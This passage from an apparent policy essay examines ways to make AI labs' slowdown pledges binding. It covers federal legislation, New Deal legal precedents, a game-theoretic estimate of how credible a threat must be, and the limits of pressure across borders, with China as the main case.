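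Amodei also wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Officials had already acted without one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that they intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. In a commentary on a federal bill, LawAI, a legal research group, criticises the use of powers that were never designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. A lab would have good reason to fear a pledge that the government could enforce in the same way.

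Amodei is right that a law can bind a lab that refuses to sign a pledge. But to make labs comply, an agency would still need evaluators, reliable tests and penalties large enough to matter. Lobbying by his company, Anthropic, also raises doubts. In October, it circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes these terms from Politico and calls the bill a bad joke. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says it is the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported, according to Common Dreams (2026). Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support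 or oppose it publicly.

Other proposals divide the work differently. According to Axios, Hassabis wants the industry to fund his proposed standards body and the federal government to oversee it. The body would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling models. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor would certify that they had done so, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Only the very largest developers would also have to show a licensed organisation that their framework was adequate.

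### Could a government extend the pledge to everyone?

Congress could also require the remaining labs to follow a pledge that several had already signed. It tried this with other industries in 1933, when the National Industrial Recovery Act let trade associations write codes of conduct that became binding on a whole industry if the president approved them. The codes were exempt from antitrust law. Two years later, in *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck the system down because Congress had given away its lawmaking power without setting proper standards.

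In 1936 the Court rejected a version that looks even more like an activation quorum. A coal mining law let companies that produced more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on working hours with a majority of miners, and those hours then bound every other mine. The Court objected in *Carter v. Carter Coal* that this let companies regulate their own competitors.

Farmers have a system that survived, in which the agriculture secretary can issue an order controlling how an industry markets a crop. The order usually needs approval from two-thirds of the growers who vote, or from growers who produce two-thirds of the crop, and it then binds even those who voted against it. Labs could similarly propose terms and vote on them, provided Congress set the standard and an agency made the decision.

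### Three objections

Many critics, including David Sacks, the former White House adviser, fear regulatory capture. The American Conservative argues that a law of the kind Amodei wants would stifle new companies, because only large ones could afford to comply. A high threshold would answer much of that objection. The FRONTIER Act's main duties apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending, so few start-ups would have to comply. But a threshold would not stop the leading labs from influencing what counts as safe enough. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, warn that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably tell what a new model will be able to do.

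The Trump administration doesn't want a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is partly because the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China, as Huamani and Chan reported for the Associated Press in September. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but one political scientist told Stanton that Trump would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Another expert thought that Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate.

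Other critics think Amodei's law would be too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules were in place. Sanders argued that someone driving towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Under a ban, regulators wouldn't have to decide how much faster each new model might safely be, but they would still have to use unreliable tests to decide when a model had surpassed people.

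### Would the threat of a law be enough?

A threat might persuade reluctant labs to sign without Congress having to pass anything. Suppose four labs in the five-lab game have put a pledge into effect. The fifth gets 4 by staying out or 2 by joining. Congress then threatens to impose the same restraint on all five if the last one refuses. Each lab would get 1.5 under the law, because compliance would cost it 0.5. If *t* is the chance that Congress carries out the threat, the fifth lab does better by joining when

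4(1 − *t*) + 1.5*t* < 2,

so *t* must be more than 80 percent. A likely veto keeps the chance of a new federal law well below that. A harsher law would need less credibility. If it left the fifth lab with −1, a threat with a 40 percent chance would be about enough, but Congress might find such a law harder to pass.

American industries have responded to such threats before, with mixed results. Senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993 and introduced a bill for a federal rating commission early the next year. Game companies launched their own ratings board in September 1994, and it still rates games. In 2012, while the White House was promoting a privacy law, online advertisers promised to respect a browser setting that asked websites not to track users. Congress never passed the law, advertisers never generally honoured the setting, and the group writing a standard for it closed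 in 2019. Ratings cost the game companies little, but advertisers would have lost money by giving up tracking. A slowdown would be more like giving up tracking, so the government would have to maintain the threat for as long as the pledge lasted.

### Would a law make the pledge unnecessary?

A law that imposed the same limit on every relevant lab would make the pledge largely unnecessary. But Congress may take years to pass one, and AI labs could sign a pledge sooner if they had legal permission. Labs could also use the pledge to test a waiting period or a way of measuring capability before Congress made either compulsory. The pledge could end automatically once a law at least as strict took effect, so that labs would not have to answer to both a custodian and a regulator for the same duty.

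A pledge could also delay legislation. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, has called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress propose mandatory safeguards. A weak pledge would help his side and might leave the public worse off than no pledge at all.

A law can also weaken a pledge. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan bill, would override state AI laws. If Congress replaced SB 53 with something looser, California might no longer be able to enforce a pledge that a signer had put into its framework under that law. The drafters should therefore make sure the pledge works as a contract even if the laws change.

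### What remains out of reach across borders

American law can't make a Chinese lab slow down. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that if only the United States paused, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. It describes two main policies, holding back Chinese development or making a deal with China.

According to Stanton, Amodei would combine regulation at home with controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for American models. Diario TI reports his estimate that American labs are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But export controls can't produce agreement by themselves, and LawAI's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests easing some of that pressure in return for restraint. That would be a conditional pledge between governments, with the same problems as one between labs, and neither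 side would easily let the other inspect its data centres.

So far the two governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to continue their talks. A warning about an accident could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither country has accepted a limit on development.

There is also a British proposal for a global pact, but so far Britain has obtained only more promises from companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signers of the Dumfries House Principles in early December, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles followed a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland, and they commit the companies to "a human-centred approach" to AI. A pact among governments would need more precise terms, and countries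 could block it by staying out, as they can with the test-ban treaty.

Governments can put some pressure on foreign labs through trade. The EU's act covers any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. Altman has proposed an international body, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and limit market access for those that failed to qualify. Such pressure could work on a lab that needs Western customers or chips, but it would do little about a lab that builds models for its own government or a model that anyone can already download.
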